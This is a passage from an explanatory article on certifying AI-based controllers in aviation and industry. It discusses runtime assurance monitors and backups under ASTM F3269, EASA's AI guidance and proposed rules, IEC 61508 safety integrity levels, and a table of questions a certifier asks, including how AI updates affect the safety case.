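The structure of this argument is useful, but a certifier would find several weaknesses in the example. If two networks make the same mistake, they agree and the alarm does not go off. That could easily happen if developers train all three networks the same way. The network in the study had a mean squared error four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, and all its data came from a simulated camera on the right wing.

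The study also does not give the length of a cycle. An aircraft travelling at 40 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off course moves about 2 metres sideways each second. That drift would be tolerable over ten cycles of 0.1 seconds, but over ten cycles of one second the aircraft would move 21 metres and leave a runway 30 metres wide.

A stricter filter does not solve the problem, because a rejected image produces no steering data. If fog made all three filters reject their images at once, the result would be the other catastrophic failure. An alarm does not by itself transfer control to a backup. One version has no human supervisor, and the study does not specify what would steer the aircraft after the alarm. Under F3269, that operating point has no coverage.

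Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list of failures is complete. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to detect its failures during operation. They show what evidence a level A case would need, but much of it does not yet exist.

### Europe's approach

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), unlike ASTM, expects developers to assure the AI itself by controlling how it learns and making its behaviour explainable. Where they cannot do this completely, they may reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the AI's output and recovering through a traditional backup. This is one form of what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, which cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. EASA may require the monitor and backup to be independent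 of the AI.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation among the framework's elements. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules the agency intends to amend.

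The first proposal does not cover AI that operates with little or no human involvement, where a monitor matters most. A new draft of the concept paper, which EASA opened for ten weeks of comments in June 2026, explores such AI and adds reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. EASA (2026), a status paper for a September conference, still described both documents as proposals.

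### Whether any authority accepts F3269

ASTM expected the 2017 edition of F3269 to become an acceptable means of compliance, a method that an authority agrees will satisfy its rules. It anticipates that the 2021 edition will help authorities accept functions that are difficult to certify by traditional methods. ASTM's description of the standard names no authority that has accepted it, and neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's status paper mentions it.

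As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any authority has accepted F3269 for a particular aircraft, since project agreements are often confidential. An applicant should therefore get written agreement from its own authority before relying on the standard.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are also developing a standard for assuring the AI itself. Their joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. When it presented its draft guidelines to the FAA, in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it had published only a statement of concerns and a taxonomy.

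### Grading by failure on demand

Industrial plants often use another standard, IEC 61508, which grades a safety function by how reliably it must work. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, the grade depends on its average probability of failure on demand. The lowest grade, SIL 1, allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each higher grade is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. For functions needed more often, the grade depends on dangerous failures per hour. This hourly measure would apply in the earlier hazard budget, where the AI causes one demand per 1,000 hours, or about nine in a year of continuous running.

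Suppose a plant can tolerate one accident in 20 million hours, and its AI causes one demand per 10,000 hours. The protection can then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If a better AI causes only one demand per 100,000 hours, the protection can fail on up to 1 in 200, which is SIL 2. Under the F3269 rule, the trusted parts would keep the same level with either AI, because the level depends on how bad the harm could be and not on how often the AI errs.

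The industrial method fits the hazard budget more naturally and covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Its weakness is that it gives credit for a low demand rate, and someone has to establish that rate for an AI that may change. The aviation rule avoids this problem, but a design assurance level describes how rigorously engineers worked and doesn't by itself provide a miss rate for the budget.

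### The certifier's questions

Whichever standard applies, a certifier needs answers to much the same questions.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Common weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: what harm could a missed detection or an unneeded takeover cause? | A hazard assessment for each phase of operation, covering both | "The AI was very accurate in testing" |
| Coverage: where do a monitor and a suitable backup both exist? | A map of operating points with matched pairs, and a trigger at its edge | Separate lists of monitors and backups |
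| Threshold: how does it follow from the safety limit? | A proof of the switching rule and a margin budget with a measurement behind each item | A value that worked in simulation |
| Sensors: could one bad reading mislead both the AI and the monitor? | A common-cause analysis, and tests that corrupt the shared readings | Two computers that read the same sensor |
| Timing: what is the longest time from measurement to the backup taking effect? | A worst-case analysis on the final hardware, confirmed by tests | The average computing time |
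| Monitor failure: what controls the machine if the monitor stops or wrongly gives permission? | A planned response for each phase, checked by fault injection | "The monitor would raise an alarm" |
| Backup readiness: will it work at the moment of handover? | Continuous checks of the backup and its sensors, and tests from the edge of the safe set | One successful recovery from steady flight |
| Return of control: what must be true before the AI resumes? | A stricter test than the one for takeover, and a limit on repeated takeovers | "The alarm has cleared" |
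| AI update: which parts of the case depend on the old version? | A list of every assumption about the AI, checked against the new version | "The monitor has not changed" |

Most of the weak answers are true but address an easier question. Average computing time, for instance, is easy to measure, but the slowest decision can take far longer, as it did on the wheeled robot. The limit on repeated takeovers reflects the 2017 edition of F3269, which treats several takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the AI is not working properly.

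### Can the AI change freely?

The last question in the table is the most disputed. ASTM says one benefit of F3269 is that the AI can be revised quickly, during and after certification, with as few changes to the approval as possible.

The FAA's roadmap, by contrast, calls for safety assurance of each new version of a trained AI, with proportionate effort. Brat and Pai also argue that a monitor doesn't relieve developers of their duty to assure the AI. In their view, applicants have to show that the whole system is safe, and assuring the AI adds a second line of defence against unforeseen harmful interactions. They note that F3269 itself tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. They add that without assurance objectives for the AI, nobody could judge whether its design was poor.

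ASTM's claim is sound for the proof that the monitor keeps the machine safe, but only under these conditions:

- The proof covers any AI, as the switching proof and the theorem by Wan and colleagues do. A miss rate measured on the old version's mistakes does not qualify.
- The new version's commands stay within the range that the proof assumes. In NASA's braking example, the new AI must not be able to accelerate harder than A.
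- The new version operates only where coverage exists.
- It cannot bypass the monitor or slow it down. A larger network on a shared chip might use memory or processor time that the monitor needs.
- The monitor and the backup use nothing that the AI computes, or engineers check those outputs again. *Synergistic Simplex*, which takes lane boundaries from the AI, would need such a check.

Even when all of these conditions hold, an update to the AI can change the risk. Suppose the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any demand, regardless of which AI it is monitoring, and an update raises the demand rate from one per 1,000 hours to one per 200 hours. Missed detections then rise from one to five per million hours, although the monitor is unchanged. An update can also make the AI operate closer to the threshold, which causes more unneeded takeovers and more harm from the backup.

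An update to the AI controller therefore need not mean repeating the proof or the verification of the monitor's code, but the hazard budget does have to be reassessed. A certifier could agree in advance on the tests each update must pass, such as checks of command range and timing, a simulation campaign to measure demands and takeovers, and a trial period in which the new version runs without controlling anything. Updates that stayed within the agreed limits could then go into service quickly, while others would need a fuller review.

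This arrangement does not work for an AI that keeps learning in flight, because there is no finished version to test. F3269 includes an example, contributed by an FAA specialist, of an autopilot that learns in flight, with a trusted backup and a pilot who can take over if the backup fails. In its later roadmap, the FAA expects the assurance of such systems to remain a research problem until at least mid-2027.
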